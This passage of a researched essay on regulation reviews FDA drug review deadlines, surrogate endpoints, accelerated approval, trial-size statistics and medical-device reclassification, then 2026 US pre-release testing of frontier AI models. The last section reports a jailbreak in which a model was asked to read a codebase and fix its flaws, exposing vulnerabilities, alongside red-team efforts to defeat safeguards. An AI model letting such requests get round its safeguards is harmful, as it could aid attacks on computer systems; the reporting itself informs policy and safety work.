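Drugs approved after the deadline had fewer problems than those approved just before it. If the only explanation were that difficult drugs take the longest to review and would cause more trouble under any timetable, the later approvals should have had at least as many problems. The pattern fits the idea that some reviewers stopped asking questions because time had run out. It could also arise if the FDA sent the most worrying applications back to the companies and approved them only once the companies had dealt with the problem.

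Economists and other staff at the FDA challenged the data in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. Using the agency's own records, they found no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data, reran the analysis and still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Carpenter and a different group of co-authors reported the same pattern in a longer paper in 2012. The effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain, and a problem with last-minute approvals would not mean that fast reviews are generally dangerous.

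Studies of review speed also disagree. The economist Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) found more reports of serious side effects for drugs the FDA reviewed faster. Grabowski and Richard Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008) found no significant link after allowing for differences between the drugs. Both relied on reports that doctors and companies send to the FDA, and the number of reports depends on a drug's use and publicity as well as its danger. The FDA also gives faster reviews to drugs for serious diseases, whose patients are more likely to die whichever drug they take. Berndt and colleagues avoided the reporting problem by counting withdrawals, and found no significant increase after 1992, but withdrawals are too few to rule out a moderate one.

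Faster review may also have affected safety by leaving American reviewers with less evidence from patients abroad. When the United States approved drugs years after Britain, reviewers could see what had happened to British patients. Thalidomide is the extreme case. In *Eliminating the U.S. Drug Lag* (2013), Olson found that drugs with a shorter lag behind foreign markets had more serious side effects reported in the United States. Some country has to approve a drug first, and the rare side effects that once came to light among British patients are now more likely to appear first among Americans.

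## Cancer trials, surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Proving that a drug works takes much longer for some diseases than for others, so a rule that requires proof can change which drugs companies develop as well as how many. The effect is easiest to see in cancer. The FDA usually wants evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, and a trial can't show this until many patients have died.

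### How patents favour short trials

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread. Researchers followed the men for about 13 months, and the trial took three years in total. The other tested a treatment for early-stage cancer, which required nine years of follow-up and took 18 years in total. A company paid for the short trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

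An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before they begin human trials. A company that filed at the start of a three-year trial would have 17 years to sell the drug without competition, compared with two years after an 18-year trial. Since 1984 companies have been able to get back half a year of patent life for each year of trials, up to five years. That would raise the two years to seven, but drugs for early-stage cancer would still be a much worse investment than drugs that need only short trials.

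Budish and colleagues counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and compared them with patients' survival:

| Purpose of trial | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has come back | Poor, but not in the data | 17,679 |
| Treat cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Treat cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
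| Prevent cancer | Not applicable | 523 |

They then divided the data into 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Combinations with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials, and the pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients. But it may also exist because scientists had fewer good ideas for treating early cancers, or because doctors saw less need for new drugs when most patients already survived.

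### The comparison with blood cancers

Leukemias and lymphomas offer a way to test these explanations. Doctors can see whether a treatment is working from the patient's blood and bone marrow, and the FDA has long accepted such measurements as surrogate endpoints. In a sample of approvals from 1990 to 2002, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% for other cancers.

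If long trials discourage companies, surrogates should make the most difference for cancers that patients survive for years and little difference for cancers that kill quickly, since those trials are short anyway. Budish and colleagues found this pattern. Blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, but there was no clear difference among the deadliest cancers. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have attracted more research at every survival rate. It's still possible that the slower blood cancers happened to have more good ideas to test.

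Survival also improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003. Budish and colleagues estimated that if other cancers had improved in the same way, their five-year survival rates would have been 13 percentage points higher on average, adding about one year of life per patient. For all Americans diagnosed in 2003, the estimated loss was 890,000 life-years (95% confidence interval roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million), worth $89 billion at $100,000 per life-year ($7 billion to $172 billion).

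That interval covers only statistical uncertainty. The estimate also assumes that researchers could have found equally reliable surrogates for other cancers, which may not be true. It doesn't measure the harm done by the 1962 law, because the data start in 1973 and a company that wanted to know whether its drug prolonged life would need a long trial under any law.

### Patents or impatience?

Companies may also avoid long trials because their managers or investors care too little about distant profits. A company that discounts the future by 15% a year values $100 of profit at $66 if it arrives in three years, but at $12 if it arrives in 15. At a discount rate of 5%, which is closer to what economists often use for society as a whole, the values are $86 and $48.

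Government-funded trials help show whether companies are unusually reluctant. Public funders also ran fewer trials for cancers with better survival, but the decline was steeper for companies: about 13% for each ten percentage points of survival, compared with 9% for public funders. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, public funders paid for all except six that were probably data errors. The FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer, and every one relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial. (The surrogate for cervical cancer vaccines was infection with the virus that causes the disease.)

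This is good evidence that companies avoid long trials more than public funders do, although about half the trials did not list a sponsor. It does not show whether patents or impatience is the main reason, and Budish and colleagues don't claim to know. The reason matters for policy because starting the patent term when a drug goes on sale would help only if patents are part of the problem, whereas reliable surrogates and research subsidies would help in either case.

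### Accelerated approval

Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails or never happens. Unlike the review deadlines also introduced in 1992, accelerated approval changes the evidence a company needs before it can sell a drug.

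The risk is that a drug improves the surrogate without helping the patient. This is hard to predict because a surrogate that works for one drug can fail for another. Budish and colleagues note that companies developed statins, which prevent heart attacks, largely on evidence that they lowered "bad" cholesterol. Torcetrapib also lowered it, but patients who took the drug died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

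Cancer trials often measure how much a tumour shrinks, or how long a patient lives before it grows. *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* (2015) argues that these measures show a drug is biologically active but don't reliably predict whether patients will do better. They are still very common. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* (2022), only a third of the randomised trials in those cancers used survival as their main measure, and 12% of the breast cancer trials did.

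*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2017) adds that surrogates may not even save much time. Companies used to test new cancer drugs first in very ill patients, whose trials are short whichever endpoint they use. With surrogates, companies can start with healthier patients, who are a larger market but take longer to study. Budish and colleagues would welcome this change because it directs research toward early-stage cancer, but it is an improvement only if the surrogate accurately predicts whether patients benefit.

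Confirmatory trials have a mixed record. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024, *JAMA*) examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the drugs had been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives in 20 of the 46 cases (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, so at least nine received full approval without that evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were awaiting a decision.

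Some of the unproven drugs may work. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which makes any survival benefit harder to detect. But a company has little reason to hurry a trial that could take its product off the market. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had missed their original completion date.

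The FDA does sometimes withdraw approval. In 2008 it allowed Genentech to sell Avastin for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival. The FDA revoked its approval for that use in 2011, over the company's objections. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval was for Biogen's aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. After analyzing more complete data, it reported that patients on the high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. The FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and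 one was uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, using the reduction in amyloid as a surrogate. Three advisers resigned. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and had until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, so few patients took it. In 2024 Biogen gave up on aducanumab and ended the confirmatory trial early.

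Amyloid may have been a reasonable surrogate. Lecanemab, a similar drug that also removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large 2022 trial. The better criticism of the aducanumab decision is that the FDA already had two trials that measured decline directly, with conflicting results, and relied on the surrogate instead of waiting for a third. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial start before approval, and made it easier for the agency to withdraw a drug.

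### Faster trials with the FDA's help

Better trial design can also speed up a drug's development. In 2012 Congress created the Breakthrough Therapy designation for drugs that treat serious diseases and look much better than existing treatments in early trials. Senior FDA staff advise the company on its remaining trials, but the legal standard of proof stays the same.

Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, estimated how much time this saved. Breakthrough drugs are unusually promising, so the researchers matched 60 of them with 23 drugs from before 2012 that would probably have qualified. They then compared the change between these groups with the change among ordinary drugs over the same years.

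The designation shortened the time from the start of late-stage trials to the application by 23%, or about one year out of four. From phase 3 onward, inexperienced companies gained the most. The researchers found no increase in reported side effects per patient in the first six months on the market, and their estimates suggest that an increase of more than 20% is unlikely.

They concluded that the programme had brought drugs to market sooner without making them less safe. However, six months is too short to reveal many slow or rare harms, and the study did not measure whether the drugs worked as well as earlier ones. The evidence for efficacy may have weakened. Phase 3 trials of breakthrough drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to conceal from patients and doctors who was getting the drug. These precautions matter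 when a drug has a modest effect, though a drug with a dramatic effect may not need them.

### How strict should a trial be?

Most trials use the same statistical standard whatever the disease. A drug that does nothing should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argue that the standard should depend on how much harm would come from approving an ineffective drug and how much from rejecting an effective one.

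Their model implies that a regulator should approve a drug if

P × B > (1 − P) × S

where P is the probability that the drug works, given the trial results and what was known beforehand, B is the harm to each patient from rejecting a drug that works, and S is the harm to each patient from approving one that doesn't. For B they use the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). For S they use the average harm from medical side effects, which is 0.07 on the same scale.

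The model also sets the size of the trial. A larger trial gives a more reliable result, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait longer. The 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo gives the results for 25 diseases, assuming that half of all drugs entering these trials work. The last column here is calculated from the rule above.

| Disease | Severity (B) | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Approve if the drug is at least this likely to work |
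|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 21% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 41% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The usual 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. If companies tested 100 pancreatic cancer drugs and 50 worked, regulators using the model's trial would approve 49 working drugs and 14 useless ones. Using a conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, they would approve 45 working drugs and one useless one. The model's trial would also need about 2,050 patients instead of 2,690.

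The direction of this result is more convincing than the numbers. If only one in five drugs worked, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer in a trial of the same size would fall to about 14%. The model also counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a working drug, although most new cancer drugs relieve only a small part of that burden. Budish and colleagues mention that Avastin extended the survival of patients with late-stage lung cancer from 10.3 to 12.3 months. If a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, B would be 0.07 and the best error rate would be around 4.5%, which is the model's figure for a type of pneumonia with the same severity and a similarly small number of patients.

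The model also leaves out money, which matters because an unproven drug can be very expensive, as aducanumab was.

### One trial instead of two

The FDA's new default of one trial plus supporting evidence applies to all drugs, not just those for deadly diseases. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, gave the agency's reasons. Makary was the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They estimated that a single large trial costs $30 million to $150 million and predicted a "surge" in drug development.

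They acknowledge that requiring two trials protects better against chance results. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But they argue that a positive trial is less likely to be a fluke than it used to be, because researchers now usually know how a drug is supposed to act and can check whether it does.

How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs work. The following table assumes that companies test 1,000 drugs and that each trial passes 90% of those that work and 2.5% of those that don't.

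| Drugs that work | Trials required | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 13 | 450 |
| 500 | Two | Fewer than 1 | 405 |
| 100 | One | 23 | 90 |
| 100 | Two | 1 | 81 |

When half the drugs work, a second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs but stops 45 good ones. Some of the good drugs would get through eventually, because a company can repeat a failed trial. When only a tenth work, relying on one trial is much riskier, because a fifth of the approved drugs are useless. The new policy is therefore easiest to defend for drugs that already have strong evidence before the trial begins.

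Prasad and Makary also argue that a second trial doesn't help if it repeats the first one's mistake, such as comparing the new drug with an outdated treatment. They say reviewers will have more time to examine the single trial, and that the FDA may still ask for more if a drug's mechanism is vague or a trial measures a surrogate. The second exception is consistent with Prasad's earlier work, since he co-wrote *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* before joining the agency. But their main example of a drug that needed little proof is imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of a surrogate, blood counts. Few drugs are as effective as imatinib, which reduced deaths from the disease enough to show in national statistics.

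Critics disagree about whether the change is dangerous or trivial. One drug developer told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s, because cancer drugs rarely needed them. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) casts doubt on a surge, and Kaplan found that one study was already the most common basis for approval, which supports that view. AJMC, a medical news outlet, expects the change to mainly affect drugs for common diseases. These are often the less deadly diseases, for which Isakov and colleagues would want stricter trials. Former FDA officials also objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

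Days later the FDA proposed a separate route for treatments designed for individual patients with rare diseases (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). A conventional trial is impossible if only a handful of people could ever take the drug.

In January 2026 the FDA had also published draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains that researchers can then estimate the probability that a treatment works, instead of asking how surprising the results would be if it didn't. That probability is the P in Isakov and colleagues' rule. The FDA would still have to decide how high P should be for each disease.

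## Medical devices whose testing rules were relaxed

The 1962 law applied to every new drug at once, so economists had to use Britain or earlier years to estimate what would have happened without it. Medical devices allow a better comparison. The FDA has relaxed the rules for some types of device but not for similar ones, which show roughly what would have happened to the first group without the change. Studies of these changes provide the best modern evidence on how testing before sale affects innovation.

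### The three risk classes

Congress gave the FDA broad power over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The agency sorts device types into three classes. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives the costs and shares in this table:

| Class | Examples | What a company must do before sale | Average cost of FDA requirements | Share of device types |
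|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors, elastic bandages | Usually just register its facility | Not given | 41% |
| II (moderate risk) | Infusion pumps | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, usually without a large trial | $24 million | 56% |
| III (high risk) | Heart stents | Submit clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective | $75 million | 2% |

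Markedly new devices normally start in Class III because nobody yet knows their risks. The cost figures come from Makower, Meer and Denend's *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), a survey of about 200 mostly young companies, which had an interest in making regulation look expensive. The companies also said that getting a high-risk device to market took 54 months in the United States and 11 in Europe.

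### Patents, products and prices

Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices. Rogers also studied a larger group that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Rogers left out changes that companies had requested, because a company may ask for easier rules when it has a new product ready.

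The preferred comparison matches each of these device types with two that the FDA did not reclassify and that had similar numbers of patents and new companies beforehand. If patents rise from 8 to 25 a year for the reclassified type and from 8 to 13 for its matches, the estimated effect is 12 extra patents a year. Rogers also compared the reclassified types with devices for similar conditions, and with devices whose rules the FDA relaxed only later. Patenting had followed similar trends in the reclassified and matched groups for a decade before the changes, which makes the comparison more credible.

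These are the results with the matched devices, per device type and year:

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 before, 11.6 more after | 16.5 before, 10.4 more after (not statistically significant) |
| New products submitted to the FDA | 0.95 before, 3.0 more after | No data, since companies no longer had to submit them |
| Companies patenting for the first time | 3.9 before, 6.4 more after | 7.5 before, 5.4 more after |
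| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | 27% lower |

The move to Class II more than doubled the number of patents and quadrupled the number of new products. Other inventors cited the later patents about three times as often, and the patents' stock-market value doubled. New products increased immediately while patents rose gradually, probably because some companies already had products that were on sale in Europe or developed but unreleased, and others started new research.

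The number of new products rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews and by 50% among those with the most. Thomas similarly found that drug rules hit small companies hardest. The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were tiny. For example, the number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600%, from one every 14 years in each device type to one every two years.

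The effects of moving devices to Class I are less certain. The increase in patents is statistically significant with two of the three comparison groups, but not with the matched devices. Rogers reports a 32% drop in prices, but that figure is in logarithmic units and corresponds to a 27% drop. The estimate covers only 15 device types, which Rogers used a language model to link to medical procedures. When human coders made the links, the drop was about 13%.

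### Why might fewer checks make devices safer?

For devices moved to Class I, Rogers estimates that reported hospitalizations were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been. Deaths were perhaps 40–70% lower, though that evidence is weaker. Removing the FDA's checks should have led to more injuries if those checks were keeping out dangerous devices. Reported injuries could have risen even if each device stayed equally safe, because more people might have used them.

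Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. In the 1990s, courts often protected makers of Class II devices from injury lawsuits because the FDA had cleared their products. Class I devices had no such clearance, so their makers lost this defence.

Suppose a device has a 10% chance of a defect that would lead to $50 million in damages, and a $1 million redesign would remove the defect. A company that the courts protect from liability saves nothing by paying for the redesign. A large company without that protection avoids an expected loss of $5 million, so the redesign is worthwhile. But a company with only $5 million in assets can't lose more than that. The redesign would reduce its expected loss by only $500,000, so the company would save money on average by taking the risk.

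The differences between companies fit this explanation. After the move to Class I, large companies became much more likely to file patents that mentioned safety, while small companies responded less and had smaller reductions in serious events. Rogers also examined more than 200 device types that the FDA moved to Class I in 2015. Most of their makers could already be sued, and safety did not change significantly.

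Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) offers another explanation, that innovation itself makes devices safer. A company that must show its device is equivalent to an old one may avoid newer and safer technology. The 2015 results count against this, because new companies entered quickly without any visible gain in safety. But those results may be too early to settle the question, since the larger decline in serious events took five to seven years to appear after the changes of the 1990s, and Rogers's data on these events end in 2019.

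There are also two reasons to doubt that deregulation caused the whole decline. First, the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first move to Class I. Second, Rogers estimates a reduction of 1.8 reported hospitalizations a year per device, but the affected devices had only 0.14 each before the change. The estimated reduction can be larger than that only because reports for the comparison devices rose. Rogers also found a decline in reports from other sources, so the addition of manufacturers' reports probably doesn't explain the whole result.

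The other problem is that the Supreme Court weakened the legal protection for Class II devices in 1996, so their makers would have faced more lawsuits even if the FDA had changed nothing. Liability may have made the devices safer, but deregulation may not have been the main reason liability increased.

The evidence for devices moved from Class III to Class II is less reassuring. Rogers concludes that severe events did not increase, but reported hospitalizations, which had averaged one every four years per device type, rose by about three a year relative to the matched devices. This increase is statistically significant. The other comparison groups show increases of almost the same size, but these are too uncertain to rule out chance. More patients were probably using the devices, so the risk to each patient may not have changed. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to records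 of medical procedures, too few to check whether it had.

Rogers also found that older types of device tended to do better after the FDA relaxed their rules. The estimates suggest that moving a device type to Class II does not reduce safety once the type is about 30 years old. For a move to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. Both thresholds are rough because they come from a small number of device types. More than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old, but only a quarter of Class II types are over 63. In a 2023 research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rogers had suggested that relaxing the rules for all 2,500 or so Class II types might be worth up to $55 billion a year. In the later version, Rogers makes a narrower case for relaxing the rules on mature devices, and proposes that small companies carry liability insurance so that insurers have a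 reason to check their products.

### The disadvantage of going first

For a new kind of device, the company and the FDA may first have to work out which tests would count as proof. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern 2014, final version 2017) examines how this affects the first company to apply. Its data covered 847 approvals of high-risk devices in 249 categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

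The first company in a category waited 7.2 months longer for approval than later ones. This was about 34% longer than the next company's wait, which implies waits of roughly 28 and 21 months. By contrast, earlier studies had found that regulators approved the first drug of its kind faster than later ones.

The delay reduces the reward for being first. If a competitor applies one year after the pioneer and both reviews take 21 months, the pioneer has the market to itself for a year. If the pioneer's review takes 28 months and the competitor's still takes 21, the pioneer has only five months alone. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the extra wait used up 16–21% of the time a pioneer could expect without competition. That implies an expected head start of about three to four years.

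Competitors benefit from the pioneer's work because they can see what evidence the FDA accepted. A company with a good idea may therefore prefer to let another company go first. Stern found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which fits this account, although they may also lack the money to develop a new kind of device under any rules.

The extra delay seems to come mainly from unclear requirements, not from the FDA's unfamiliarity with the technology. According to the Smith School of Business, Stern suggests that timely FDA guidance could remove some of the uncertainty. The agency might be able to shorten some reviews by writing down its requirements earlier, without accepting weaker evidence. But it can't write a good test for a device whose important risks nobody understands yet. Stern didn't measure whether the longer reviews made the first devices safer.

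### Heart stents in Europe and America

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the value of earlier access with the value of better information for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. Their study covered 2004 to 2013. Europe required evidence of safety and basic performance, which private certification bodies checked. The FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, usually from a large randomized trial.

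European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe, or 17 months later for the more advanced, drug-coated ones. But the American stents had better evidence behind them. The median stent had been tested in trials with 1,313 patients before its American launch. Among stents with published trials before a European launch, the median was 280 patients.

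Some stents on sale in Europe were still in trials for the American market. European doctors used these stents more over time, and the differences in use between them narrowed, as one would expect if doctors were learning which ones worked. Neither happened with stents outside American trials. One stent, CoStar, looked promising in early tests but did worse than existing stents in its American trial, and its European sales collapsed.

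Better marketing could also make sales grow, so Grennan and Town looked at the balloons that doctors use to open arteries. The rules for balloons were similar in both regions, and they found no sign of the same learning. This makes it more likely that the trials, rather than marketing, changed doctors' choices.

Grennan and Town then used doctors' choices to estimate how much doctors valued each stent and how much they disliked uncertainty. To convert these estimates into dollars, they assumed the average stent procedure was worth $5,000, a typical figure from medical cost-effectiveness studies. The table shows the effect of more testing if the same stents remain available. The last column is the average gap between what doctors expected from a stent and what it delivered.

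| Testing before sale | Examined patients who receive a stent | Average disappointment per stent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| 6 more months of trials | 26.4% | $429 |
| 18 more months | 29.0% | $292 |
| 30 more months | 30.3% | $221 |

The first six months of extra trials reduce the disappointment by $131 per stent, but the last 12 months in the table reduce it by only $71. Each extra month also delays patients' access to new stents and costs the manufacturer about $1.6 million, which may lead it to abandon some products. Weighing these effects, Grennan and Town estimated that the best policy was 16 to 17 months of trials beyond the European requirements.

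The American system was close to that optimum. Europe tested too little, and more testing could have increased the total value of stents to patients and manufacturers by about 4–6%. Accounting for Europe's free access to American trial results lowers that possible gain to 1–3%. Europe's lighter rules worked as well as they did partly because European doctors could use evidence from American trials.

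The optimal amount of testing would be different for other products. Almost no extra testing would have been worthwhile if stents had varied half as much in quality, or if hospitals could have learned as much from ordinary use as from trials. In the second case, the total value would have risen by 15–18%. But Grennan and Town found almost no learning from ordinary use in Europe, where nobody systematically recorded how patients with each stent fared.

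Europe has since tightened its rules. In a post for LSE, the two economists called this a step in the right direction for stents. According to an industry survey cited in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the median device now takes 19–22 months from application to certificate. A substantial part of that time is spent on administration, however, and the stent study is evidence only for longer trials.

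### What this says about 1962

Of these changes, moving a device from Class III to Class II comes closest to reversing the 1962 law, because it usually removes the need for a large clinical trial. If the effects were the same in reverse, stricter rules would cut patents by 58% and new products by 76%. Peltzman estimated a 61% fall for drugs. The similarity makes it more plausible that the law caused much of the fall in new drugs, but there are several reasons not to transfer the numbers directly.

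Devices usually improve in small steps. Engineers can compare a new contact lens with an old one and test many of its properties in a laboratory. A new drug molecule may have effects that nobody can predict from existing drugs, so removing drug trials would lose more information than removing device trials.

The FDA also relaxed the rules only for types of device that it already considered safe enough for lighter rules. The results therefore don't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for a random device, let alone for all of them. Part of the increase may also have come from companies moving money into the newly relaxed field. Rogers found no sign of an effect on similar devices, but the money could have come from elsewhere. If the FDA relaxed the rules for every field at once, companies would have to raise their total spending to expand all of them.

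Patents are also an imperfect measure, since many never lead to a product and a valuable patent may not make anyone healthier. Rogers found patents by searching for words from the FDA's descriptions of devices, which also picked up some drugs and related technology. When a language model screened these out, the estimated increase from moving devices to Class II was about a third smaller.

Grennan and Town measure the benefits of testing more directly, but they take the supply of inventions as given. Their estimate therefore leaves out products that companies never start developing because of the rules, which were the main loss in Peltzman's study. Their findings do cast doubt on Peltzman's argument that steady demand showed doctors had wasted little on ineffective drugs. European demand for stents without American trials was also steady, which Grennan and Town attribute to doctors learning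 almost nothing about them.

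## Government review of frontier AI models before release in 2026

An American company does not need the government's permission to release an AI model. In June 2026, however, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for 18 days and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. President Trump had just signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. These events are the closest AI regulation has come to drug approval, but almost none of the procedures that bind the FDA applied.

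### The draft order that Trump dropped in May

The government was already testing some models by agreement. In early May the Commerce Department announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs these tests.

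The White House then drafted an order under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning and reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

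Press reports differed on whether the draft made review compulsory. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a version that "called on" companies to submit models at least 90 days ahead, which sounds like a requirement with a minimum notice period. But the leaked text, which Gizmodo quotes, states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* also describes the review as voluntary, with 90 days as the maximum. Officials had floated a compulsory review earlier in the month and then backed away from it, which may explain the confusion.

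A 90-day review period would have given reviewers a heavy workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that pace, if every review took the full 90 days, the government would have been examining about six models at once, compared with two under a 30-day limit. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a version of the order with a 30-day limit on June 2.

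### What the June order allows

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A model whose main danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

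A company can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can repair their own systems before attackers can use the model. The 30-day limit applies only to the period before the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does.

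On paper, the June order is weaker than even the 1938 drug law, which required companies to apply and let the FDA reject their applications. Under the order, companies don't have to submit anything, and the government has no power to reject the models it reviews.

The order also contains the May draft's clause against licensing, and White House officials wrote in a social media post, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026). But the clause means only that this section of the order does not authorize a licensing requirement. Another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

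### The suspension of Claude Fable

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, only days after their release. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It had no practical way to block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for all customers.

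Researchers at Amazon had reported a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government held every company to this standard, nobody could release a new model.

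Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, while the government did not publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders could not judge who was right. The FDA's approval of aducanumab was also controversial, but critics could compare the decision with the trial results and the advisers' votes.

Testing before release had not protected Anthropic either. The company had worked for weeks with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. But a good result did not give the company an approval it could rely on.

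Commerce most likely acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the Anthropic order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Although the order was about foreigners, it led to a recall that also covered every American customer.

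Drug withdrawals have sometimes been much slower. The FDA took decades to remove some of the older drugs that the expert panels had found unproven. American drug law allows the immediate suspension of a drug that is an imminent hazard, but the maker then gets an expedited hearing. Anthropic instead sent a technical team to Washington and negotiated.

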